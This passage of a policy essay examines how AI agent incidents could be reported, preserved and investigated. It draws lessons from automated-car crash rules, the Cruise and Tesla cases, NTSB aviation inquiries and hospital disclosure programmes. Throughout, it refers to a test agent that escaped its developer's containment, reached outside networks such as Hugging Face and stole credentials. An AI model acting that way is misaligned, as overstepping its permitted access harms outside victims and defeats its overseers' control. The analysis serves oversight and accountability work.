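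The developer's staff might also want to change a log after an incident. Keeping the log on a separate server protects it from the agent, but *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the company runs that server, outsiders still have to trust the company. Storing the log's fingerprints outside the company reduces the need for trust while keeping the contents private.

### What keeping the records would cost

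If each of the 17,600 or so actions that Hugging Face recovered took up 10 kilobytes, the whole record would need

17,600 × 10 kilobytes = 176,000 kilobytes = 176 megabytes

which fits easily on a phone. At a cloud storage price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping it for a year would cost about 4 cents.

Full traces are larger because they include the reasoning text and the results of every command. If the 1,300 traces that METR and Redwood received averaged three million tokens at four bytes each, they would take up about 16 gigabytes and cost roughly $4 a year to store. The cost of storage therefore does not justify discarding the records of a known incident.

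Nobody knows in advance which runs will matter. Information Age reports that OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of records, or 50 million gigabytes. At the same price, storing them would cost $12 million a year, which equals only 24 days of the company's spending on the review. Slower archive storage can cost a twentieth as much.

Reading the records takes far more work than keeping them. A person would need 66 million years to read OpenAI's 50 petabytes without stopping, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, so the company is using AI to search them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cautions that collecting information about incidents doesn't by itself reduce risk. Somebody still has to work out what went wrong, and the methods for doing so with AI are immature.

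OpenAI said it was working back through its records "month by month". If it had been deleting traces after six months, a review in October would have found none from before April. Six months is a reasonable minimum, but a developer should probably keep a smaller set of records for longer, including network logs, alerts and decisions to start or stop a run.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

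The strongest objection to a broad preservation rule comes from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI for using its articles to train ChatGPT. The newspaper wanted evidence that the chatbot reproduced those articles for users, and argued that people who had used ChatGPT to avoid paying for the articles might delete their conversations.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. It now had to keep them even when a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. The order covered the free version of ChatGPT and most individual subscriptions, but not the products for large businesses and universities.

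OpenAI objected that the order made it break its promises to users, most of whom had no connection to the dispute. This objection was serious because people tell ChatGPT about their health, their marriages and their legal problems. A district judge nevertheless upheld the order in June. Katten notes that he did so despite objections that it would require OpenAI to keep billions of conversations.

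The two sides later agreed to end the order, and Judge Wang approved the agreement in October 2025. OpenAI could resume its ordinary deletions from 26 September, about four and a half months after the order began, but had to keep the logs it had already saved for the case. Judge Wang then ordered OpenAI to give the other side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

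A random sample can show fairly reliably how often a chatbot reproduces articles, so the newspaper could rely on a small fraction of the conversations. But sampling is a poor way to look for a rare intrusion. A 1% sample of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six that led to a breach.

A rule for agents should be narrowed differently, by type of run. It could require the developer to keep the records of every run in which it has reduced a model's safeguards or given it hacking tools, for a fixed period. An alert or an outside complaint would automatically extend that period, even if no one expected a lawsuit. This would remove most of the privacy objection, because these tests involve no customer conversations to store.

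Some private information would remain. An agent that enters a real company may copy credentials or personal data into its trace, and the people affected have good reason to want them deleted. The *aiAuthZ* design lets the operator erase an entry's encrypted contents after a set time while keeping its fingerprint, so the rest of the chain still passes the check. Erasing the contents protects privacy but destroys part of the evidence, so a developer should not do it while an investigation is open.

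Traces from agents sold to the public would raise the privacy problem again, since they may include a customer's emails, files and bank details. A better compromise would be to keep these traces for a shorter period and record the agents' actions without their full contents.

### Trade secrets and dangerous models

A developer will also worry about its trade secrets. Reasoning text can reveal how the developer trained a model, and a rival with enough of that text might use it to train a competing one. Alabama's subpoena mentions only legal privilege as a ground for withholding documents. The state's evidence rules include a limited privilege for trade secrets, but a judge can override it to prevent fraud or injustice.

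These concerns justify limiting who reads the records, but not deleting them. A court could appoint an expert to read them at the developer's offices, as METR and Redwood's investigators did, except that the judge would decide what to publish instead of the company. If the developer had already stored fingerprints of its logs elsewhere, the expert could also check whether anyone had altered the logs since.

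The model itself presents a more serious risk, because a thief would have a capable hacking agent to use against anyone. But an investigator may want to run it again to see whether it repeats the behaviour, which METR and Redwood could not do. OpenAI (2026) said in July that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype. This seems a reasonable way to preserve evidence without leaving the model in use.

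Alabama asked OpenAI to produce "all materials relating" to that model. Read literally, the request could include the model's weights, and the subpoena's instructions call for delivery on a CD, a DVD or an external hard drive. The state probably does not want to keep such a model in its own offices. OpenAI could store the encrypted copy, give the state its cryptographic fingerprint, and let independent experts test the model on machines with no outside connection.

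## Crash reports and crash data from automated cars

Companies that make or operate automated cars in the United States must report crashes to the federal government, and people hurt in those crashes can use data the cars recorded when they sue. No comparable American system exists for AI agents, so cars offer the best evidence of how reporting, records and liability might work together.

The reporting duty comes from the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued in June 2021. An existing statute lets NHTSA order anyone to file reports or answer specific questions, so it didn't need a new law from Congress. NHTSA sent the original order to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. The current version names 106.

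NHTSA's older reporting rules provided little useful information about crashes of automated cars. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that manufacturers reported only some deaths and injuries, once a quarter, and only after someone had alleged a defect. The reports didn't identify which cars had automated systems.

### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, applies to manufacturers of vehicles, suppliers of driving software and other equipment, and operators of driverless fleets. It distinguishes automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, from Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control the speed but require the driver to keep watching the road.

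A crash counts if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before the impact, which allows for a system that hands control back to the driver at the last moment. The deadlines run from the day the company receives notice of the crash:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
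| An air bag deploys | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage only | 15th of the following month | No report |

The last row covers damage likely to exceed $1,000. It also covers smaller damage if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle in the crash.

A company has notice as soon as it receives an allegation from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. It must file a report even if it hasn't verified the facts, and can send corrections later. OpenAI, by contrast, waited for more facts after the Medicare breach before it contacted anyone.

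Until 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. They complained that this kept staff on call through weekends and holidays, and NHTSA conceded that its follow-up often did not begin for several days. It set the new limit at five days because evidence might disappear if companies had longer. New York's 72-hour deadline for AI incidents will be of little value if the state office takes a week to read the reports.

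The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. A car company that withheld a single report for 36 days could owe just over $1 million, about the most California can fine an AI developer for one violation, and the penalty would increase with each further day of delay.

The order also covers prototypes on public roads, whereas AI reporting laws rarely require reports about models that are still being tested. NHTSA's approach makes more sense for risks to outsiders, since a car that isn't yet on sale can still hit a pedestrian.

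### What the reports are good for, and where they mislead

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism". Agency staff use the reports to choose which crashes to examine more closely. They can then inspect the vehicle, demand more information, open a defect investigation or seek a recall. NHTSA says that reports on Level 2 systems alone have informed numerous investigations. It is hard to tell how many recalls began with a report, because the agency also learns about defects from police reports, news coverage and customers' complaints.

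The reporting burden is modest. NHTSA expects more than 100 companies to file a total of 9,574 reports and updates a year, at about two hours each. The total of 19,208 hours is roughly the work of ten full-time employees. Even so, the agency stopped collecting some reports of minor collisions in 2025 because they seldom gave it anything to act on. This supports sorting AI incidents by seriousness.

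NHTSA's reporting trigger is also easier to apply than California's trigger for AI incidents. The agency defined a crash broadly and objectively to leave companies few judgement calls. An engineer can see whether an air bag deployed, but might struggle to decide whether a model's deception "materially" increased the risk of a catastrophe.

The figures are much less reliable for comparing companies, because the order doesn't require them to report the number of vehicles or the miles they drive. Suppose one company reports 50 crashes over a period when its cars drove ten million miles, and another reports 10 crashes over one million miles. The published totals would make the first company look five times worse, even though it had five crashes per million miles and the second had ten.

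NHTSA says it can request mileage during an investigation, which is reasonable if the aim is to find defects. An AI regulator that wanted to compare developers would need each developer's number of test runs from the start.

Differences in the cars' equipment also distort the totals. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed crash data may report more crashes because it knows about more of them. Some companies have confused the two kinds of system in their reports, and the same crash can appear more than once. Comparisons over time are risky too, because a fall in reports after June 2025 could reflect the narrower rules.

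A manufacturer can take weeks to learn that one of its cars has crashed. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, cites an investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned of one crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other after a month, when federal investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the collection to report crashes. Under the order, the five-day deadline begins only when the company hears about the crash.

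Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to find and report their cars' crashes if they are technically able to monitor the cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, has recommended requiring new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer of any reportable crash. NHTSA kept the order unchanged in May 2026, though it plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. It also declined some commenters' request to require tamper-evident logs, because design standards for cars were outside the scope of a reporting order.

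The order does not require companies to report near misses. NHTSA rejected a proposal to add them because of the extra work for companies. In *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, Stillman reports that Waymo robotaxis repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. If a robotaxi drives past a stopped bus without hitting anything, its operator has nothing to report under the order. A bus driver or a parent can complain to the agency instead, but when an AI agent reaches an outside network and then stops, there are usually no witnesses who could do the same.

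Some of the information NHTSA receives stays secret because companies can ask it to withhold the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports objects most to hiding the written account, which is often the only part that explains what happened. The rest of each report generally becomes public, unlike the reports that AI developers send to California and New York.

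### Cruise's report without the dragging

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors failed to detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* says that Cruise employees summarised the crash to NHTSA on a video call the morning after the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of it, but technical problems kept the relevant part from playing. Cruise filed a written report that afternoon, which also left out the dragging. It sent NHTSA the full video the same day but never corrected the report, and a further report ten days after the crash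 also omitted the dragging.

The one-day deadline then in force does not explain this, because Cruise already had the video when it wrote the first report and had more than a week before the next one.

California suspended Cruise's licence to operate driverless cars. Fortune (2024) reported that the company's leaders left and that it laid off about a quarter of its staff. At that point Cruise also faced a possible $1.5 million fine in California over the omission and had offered to pay $75,000.

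The later federal penalties were both for what Cruise told regulators, not for how its car drove. In September 2024 NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). In November Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation. Prosecutors deferred the charge for three years and can revive it if Cruise breaks the terms, which include a safety compliance programme and annual reports. None of this money went to the pedestrian, who would have needed to bring her own claim for compensation.

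Two million dollars is a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the licence did far more damage because it stopped the company's driverless business in California. No American regulator issues permits for testing AI agents, so none could have suspended OpenAI's tests in July 2026.

The case also shows the value of asking specific questions. NHTSA's form required a description of events before, during and after the crash, which made it easy to prove that Cruise had left something out. Under SB 53, a developer gives a short, plain statement describing the incident. It could write that an agent had reached an outside system, omit that the agent stole credentials there, and argue that it had met the requirement. If the law doesn't require a report, the public may have only the developer's blog post, which can leave out a great deal without being a false record in a federal investigation.

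Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing the findings of its internal investigation and for sharing some documents it could have withheld as legally privileged. OpenAI might one day have a similar reason to hand over the analysis it commissioned from CrowdStrike through its lawyers.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was seriously injured.

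Tesla had won earlier cases by blaming drivers. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that *Benavides* was the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party. She had not bought the car or agreed to supervise it, much as Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. The judge in *Benavides* let the most important defect claims go to a jury.

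The claimants needed the car's electronic record of the crash, which Tesla said it didn't have. Their lawyers had recovered a chip from the wreck and hired a hacker known for extracting data from damaged Teslas. According to an extract from Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, published by FlowingData (2025), he found the record marked for deletion, and the chip also showed that Tesla had received a copy moments after the crash.

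Tesla then acknowledged in court that the data was on its servers. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that the company said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data was there. That may be true, since large companies do lose track of their files, but without the chip the claimants would have had little way to challenge Tesla's first answer. The spoliation rules on lost data mattered less because the record survived.

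On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and left the rest of the blame with McGee. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the jury set total compensation at $129 million. Tesla owes only its own share:

0.33 × $129 million = $42.6 million

$19.5 million of this is for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million is for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million.

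The two sides disagree about a pre-trial agreement that limited punitive damages to three times compensation. Tesla applies the multiple to its share of the compensation, about $43 million, which would cut the punitive award to $129 million and the total to $172 million. The claimants apply it to the full compensation of $129 million, so the limit would be $387 million and the jury's punitive award would stand. On either reading, the punitive award is less than five times Tesla's share of the compensation, well below the ten-to-one ratio that the US Supreme Court treats as a warning sign.

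Nobody outside the jury knows how much the missing data influenced the verdict. Tesla argued in its request for a new trial that the judge should not have admitted evidence about the data and that this evidence had prejudiced the jury. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

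Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and other groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. The case was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The Chamber argues that the law should not require a manufacturer to adopt safety features that are not standard in its industry. AI developers might make the same argument about containment measures that their competitors don't use. An Eleventh Circuit ruling on Florida law would not bind a court in California, though a judge there could find it persuasive.

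Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also sided with Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that he asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, and that Alabama and Georgia joined him. Less than three months later, he asked a Florida judge to stop OpenAI from developing models without outside approval.

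### What changes when the machine is a software agent

Benavides's family and Angulo could claim for a death and a serious physical injury, which courts have long compensated. They did not face the economic loss rule, which could defeat a negligence claim by Hugging Face. They could also rely on product liability because Tesla had sold the car, whereas OpenAI never sold its research model.

On the other hand, a developer testing its own agent has no equivalent of McGee, the driver who had stopped watching the road and on whom the jury put 67% of the blame. The developer supplies both the system and the people who are supposed to watch it, as Cruise did with its driverless cars. It could still try to shift some of the blame to an evaluator, or to a victim with weak passwords.

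The location of the evidence matters even more. A wrecked car stays at the scene, and its owner, the police or a claimant's lawyer may be able to obtain the computer inside. An agent's trace stays on the servers of the developer or evaluator, and if that company said the trace didn't exist, the victim would have no hardware to examine. A copy of the trace's digital fingerprint stored outside the company would at least let the victim prove that the trace had existed.

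Crashes are also hard to hide. They bring police, ambulances and tow trucks, and NHTSA checks outside sources such as police and media reports to see whether companies are reporting what they should. An agency that received reports about AI agents could do far less of this checking, because even the victim may not notice an intrusion. A duty to monitor is therefore even more necessary in reporting rules for agents than in rules for cars.

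That duty would be easier for an AI developer to meet than for Ford. A Level 2 car belongs to a private owner, may record little and may not transmit what it records. An agent under test runs on machines that the developer or its contractor controls, and either can log every connection the agent makes.

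## Accident investigation in aviation, kept apart from blame

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aircraft accidents in the United States. Under its procedures in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), these investigations are fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties" and are not meant to determine anyone's liability or blame. Courts decide liability separately. They can use most of the facts that the investigators collect, but not the board's conclusions.

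### From the first call to the public report

After an accident, the aircraft's operator must notify the nearest NTSB office immediately. An accident means somebody died or was seriously hurt, or the aircraft was substantially damaged. eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* also requires immediate notice of certain incidents even if nobody was hurt, including a fire in flight, an airliner landing on a taxiway, and more than $25,000 of damage to other property. Operators must also report a collision-avoidance warning if the crew had to obey it to avert a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft. Staff can recognise most of these events without estimating how bad the outcome might have been.

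The first notice contains only basic facts the operator already has, such as the aircraft, the place and the number of people hurt. A written report follows within ten days of an accident, with a statement from each crew member who is well enough to write one.

The operator must also preserve the wreckage, the flight and voice recorders, and the maintenance records until the NTSB takes them or releases them. Nobody may move the wreckage except to rescue people, protect it from further damage or protect the public, and anyone who does should photograph or sketch it first if possible. The operator must keep its internal memos about the accident too. The duty to preserve all this begins with the accident, whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit. A similar rule for AI agents would let a developer stop a run and repair its systems, but would require it to copy the affected machines first.

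A preservation rule is of limited use if the recorder overwrites its own recordings. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 over Oregon. The voice recorder kept only the latest two hours, and nobody switched it off in time after the landing, so it recorded over the emergency. Later that year Congress voted to require recorders that keep 25 hours.

NTSB investigators can enter the accident site, question anyone with relevant knowledge, copy records from any date and remove evidence. If a company refuses to hand something over, the board can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it. The board also decides how and when anyone tests the evidence, which prevents a manufacturer from taking apart a failed component before investigators have seen it.

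The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has about 400 employees for roughly 2,500 investigations a year, about 2,000 of them in aviation, according to its publication *The Party System*. It therefore uses engineers from the companies involved, which join the investigation as "parties". The manufacturer of a failed engine usually knows more about that engine than anyone at the NTSB. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, has a right to take part. The board chooses the other parties and excludes lawyers and anyone who represents claimants or insurers.

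Parties to an investigation may not withhold relevant information. If a company reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must give the investigators the findings, including any it considers legally privileged. If OpenAI had been a party to an investigation on these terms, it would have had to hand over the findings of any such review by CrowdStrike, the security company it hired through its lawyers.

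The parties check the factual reports for accuracy but take no part in the analysis. They can propose a cause, and the NTSB publishes their proposals along with the factual reports. The board then agrees on the probable cause and safety recommendations at a public meeting. A company that breaks the rules can lose its privileges. In 2024, the board cut off Boeing's access to information from the panel investigation after the company discussed the investigation with reporters.

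The arrangement still favours manufacturers. *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation*, written by a lawyer for the pilots' association AOPA, argues that pilots and their families rarely become parties and seldom see the evidence until the investigation is over. An AI board could reduce this problem by making the hacked company a party, since its engineers would have useful logs and expertise.

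### Why a developer may stay silent

Liability gives a developer a reason to contain its agents, but it can also give the developer a reason not to report a failure. Suppose an agent does $5 million of damage to a company that hasn't noticed, and there is a 20% chance that the company will ever trace the damage to the developer. If the developer reports the intrusion and accepts liability, it pays $5 million. If it stays silent, it expects to pay 20% of $5 million, or $1 million, plus 20% of any fine for not reporting. The fine would have to reach $20 million before silence cost as much as honesty:

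0.2 × ($5 million + $20 million) = $5 million

California's maximum fine for failing to report an AI incident is $1 million.

If developers were not liable for failures they reported, they could report honestly without having to pay damages. But a developer that could avoid $5 million in liability this way would have less reason to prevent the next escape, and the victim would have to pay for the damage.

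Aviation has less need for either remedy because aircraft accidents are hard to hide. If the chance of discovery were 95%, a fine of about $263,000 would make silence as expensive as reporting. AI agents' failures are easier to hide, which is a serious obstacle to copying the aviation system. Keeping an AI board's conclusions out of court would not change the sums above, because the developer would still owe $5 million once the victim knew the facts. A reporting law for agents would also need much larger fines, or a duty to monitor that made failures harder to hide.

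### Which findings a court can use

Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code bars any part of a National Transportation Safety Board report from evidence in a civil action for damages over the accident. Under eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, the bar covers the report containing the board's conclusions, including the probable cause, but not the investigators' factual reports. Board employees can testify about facts with permission from the agency's general counsel, but they can't give opinions.

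The table applies the same rules to an imaginary board investigating the Hugging Face intrusion:

| Evidence | Could Hugging Face use it in a damages suit? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's traces and alert logs | Yes, by demanding them from OpenAI |
| The investigators' timeline of what the agents did | Yes |
| An investigator's opinion that the monitoring was inadequate | No |
| The board's finding that the 7 July restart was a cause | No |
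| The same conclusion from Hugging Face's own expert, based on the traces | Yes |

Lawyers have to be careful about which document they cite. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech.*, in which a federal court in Washington state struck an NTSB board report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. The party citing the report had argued that facts from an NTSB investigation are admissible.

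There are good reasons to exclude the board's conclusions. A jury might adopt the board's view of the cause even though nobody in the lawsuit could cross-examine the people who formed it. If the conclusions were admissible, companies would also treat the investigation as the first stage of the trial, and their engineers would argue over every sentence. But exclusion means claimants must pay their own experts to reach a conclusion that the public can already read. This would be a bigger problem for AI agents than for aircraft, because few experts outside the developers have the skills and computing power to analyse millions of tokens of traces.

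An AI law would also need to specify which cases the exclusion covers. The aviation statute refers only to actions for damages, so the same wording might not keep a board's conclusions out of a case like California's, which is for penalties and court orders.

### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. AI developers were in a similar position in 2026, when several used the same evaluator, Irregular, and announced their breaches weeks apart.

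The FAA responded with a programme for reporting near misses, but pilots didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives around 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns.

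The FAA promises not to use reports sent to NASA to punish the people who send them. If the FAA learns of a mistake from another source, such as a controller, it waives the fine or suspension as long as the person sent NASA a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA hasn't found another violation by that person in the previous five years. The finding of a violation stays on record. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows the person isn't competent to fly, and it does not prevent someone who was hurt from suing.

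Investigators could learn from a similar system about an engineer's decision to let a suspicious run continue, which a company's official report might omit. The immunity would have to be different, however, because AI engineers have no government license to suspend. They are more likely to fear losing their jobs, so the useful protection would be a ban on employer retaliation.

### What hospitals learned from admitting mistakes

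Companies often assume that admitting a mistake will bring more claims. The University of Michigan's hospitals provide the best-known test of that assumption. From 2001 they investigated injuries, told patients what had gone wrong, apologised for their errors and offered compensation. When they believed the care had been reasonable, they explained why and defended the claim.

Kachalia and others (2010) examined 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007 and compared the period before the programme with the period after its full introduction:

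| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month per 100,000 patient visits | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month per 100,000 patient visits | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to settle a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Claims fell by 36% and lawsuits by 65%. The cost of compensating patients fell by about 59%.

The study had no comparison group of hospitals without a programme, and claims were falling across Michigan towards the end of the period, so some of the drop would probably have happened anyway. The hospitals also employed their doctors and ran their own insurer, which made it easier to agree on an offer. Lower costs don't necessarily mean that patients were better off, since some may have accepted less than a court would have awarded.

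Later results are encouraging but less dramatic. Lambert and others (2016) found that after a similar programme began at the University of Illinois's hospital, claims halved and staff incident reports nearly doubled. The increase in reports is especially relevant because it suggests that staff became more willing to record problems. Kachalia and others (2018) studied four Massachusetts hospitals and found that trends in claims or legal costs improved at some and worsened at none.

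Legal protection for apologies alone seems to do much less. Many American states prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) found that these laws did not reduce the risk of malpractice claims, and that doctors who don't perform surgery became more likely to face a lawsuit. An apology can alert patients to an error without compensating them for it.

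The hospital studies weaken the case for giving AI developers immunity in return for reports, since Michigan's hospitals remained liable and still did better by being open. But the victim of an escaped agent is usually a company with lawyers, which may be harder to satisfy with an explanation and an early offer. A single intrusion could also cost far more than a typical medical injury. A developer that copied Michigan's approach would tell the victim promptly, hand over the relevant records and offer to pay for the clean-up, including losses that the economic loss rule might exclude from a negligence claim.

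### Proposals for an AI investigation board

SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* notes that AI companies now largely manage investigations of their own breaches. METR and Redwood Research could examine the Hugging Face intrusion only because OpenAI invited them.

Congress can investigate too. On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley sent Sam Altman 16 questions about the intrusion and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). But a Senate subcommittee has no team of engineers who can spend months reading traces, and its priorities may change after an election.

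Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, introduced in September 2026, follows the NTSB most closely. The president would appoint the board's five members, subject to Senate confirmation. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the board could issue subpoenas but not regulate, would have to publish its findings, and would run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. It would investigate major incidents on civilian federal systems and on other systems, particularly those that support critical infrastructure. An incident at Hugging Face might qualify, but the board would have less reason to investigate one at a small company.

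Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. It would place a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* says the board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* says nobody would face liability based on the board's findings, which sounds closer to immunity. The first version would leave victims free to sue, while the second might make it harder for them to use facts the board uncovered.

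Other proposals cover parts of the same problem. The AI Kill Switch Act would require incident reports and preserved forensic records, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). A July bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would create an AI Risk Board. Officials such as the commerce secretary and the head of CISA would choose its members, so it would be much less independent than the NTSB. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, prefers a temporary commission like the one that followed the 11 September 2001 attacks. Such a commission could design a permanent board, but it couldn't investigate intrusions that happened after it closed.

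### What the board would need

The board would first need the power to compel developers, evaluators and cloud providers to hand over traces, network logs and staff messages. It would also need access to the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) distinguishes investigations by how much of the system the investigator can examine. An outsider who can only send the model questions and read its answers may see that it misbehaves but have little way to find out why. An investigator with the model's weights and training records can rerun the test, changing one condition at a time.

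Reading the evidence would be expensive. Congress gave the NTSB about $140 million for 2024, which would pay for 280 days of OpenAI's review of its old runs at $500,000 a day. A board should therefore make the developer pay for the search and spend its own money checking a sample of the results. It would also need its own computing power, because it should not borrow a developer's models to investigate that developer.

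The board would hold stolen credentials, working attack code and trade secrets, so it would need secure machines and a clear rule on publication. The NTSB can publish a company's confidential information when that information is needed to support a key finding, but it must give the company at least ten days' notice and a chance to comment. The company cannot block publication, whereas OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information from METR and Redwood's report.

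It matters that investigators are independent of the government as well as of developers. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB blamed the FAA for letting helicopters fly so close to the airport without safeguards, and for not acting on earlier recommendations to move them, as Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*. A board inside the FAA would have found it much harder to say that. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends keeping operators, regulators and investigators separate in AI too, because otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

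One drawback of separating investigation from regulation is that the NTSB can't make anyone adopt its recommendations. Ryan (2026) reports in *NTSB* that the board considered 11 of the FAA's 33 responses after the collision unacceptable. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes letting one agency both investigate AI incidents and order changes. That would avoid this problem and be faster, but the agency would sometimes have to investigate its own earlier decisions. A better compromise is an independent board whose recommendations a regulator must answer publicly by a deadline.

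### The end of the Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried a weaker kind of board for cyberattacks. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, with members from government and private companies. It couldn't compel anyone to provide evidence, but in 2024 it published a severe report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, which it said Microsoft could have prevented. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held a hearing on the board's future in January 2024 (*The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024), but Congress never gave the board a permanent legal basis.

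In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including this board. The board had not finished investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

Because the board was created by executive order, a memo was enough to dismiss all its members. Congress would have to pass another law to abolish a board created by statute, but its members still wouldn't be fully protected from removal. President Trump removed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and the agency carried on without him.

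The current bills expire when the old Congress ends in early January 2027, so members of the new one must reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). House Democrats have signalled that they want to investigate AI firms and write new rules (Johnson (2026), *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Any new law would still need the president's signature, or about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. Republican support may therefore matter more to a bill's chances than its design. Luttrell, a Republican sponsor of the ROOT CAUSE Act, chose not to run for re-election in 2026, so someone else will have to reintroduce it.

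### Where the comparison with aircraft weakens

Thousands of organisations fly aircraft, but only a handful train the most capable AI models, so removing a company's name from a report would do little to hide its identity if the report described 1,200 agents sharing a message board. An anonymous reporting system for AI would have to publish general lessons instead of individual accounts, or also collect reports from the many companies that use agents. However, the small number of developers would make it practical for an investigation board to know each one's test environment in detail before anything went wrong.

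Aircraft are also easier to examine than AI models. The FAA approves an airliner's design before the aircraft carries passengers, and hundreds of nearly identical aircraft may be available for comparison. An unreleased model's developer may be the only organisation that has run it, and may change it every few weeks. Investigators would need the exact version that escaped, so the developer would have to preserve it from the day of the incident.

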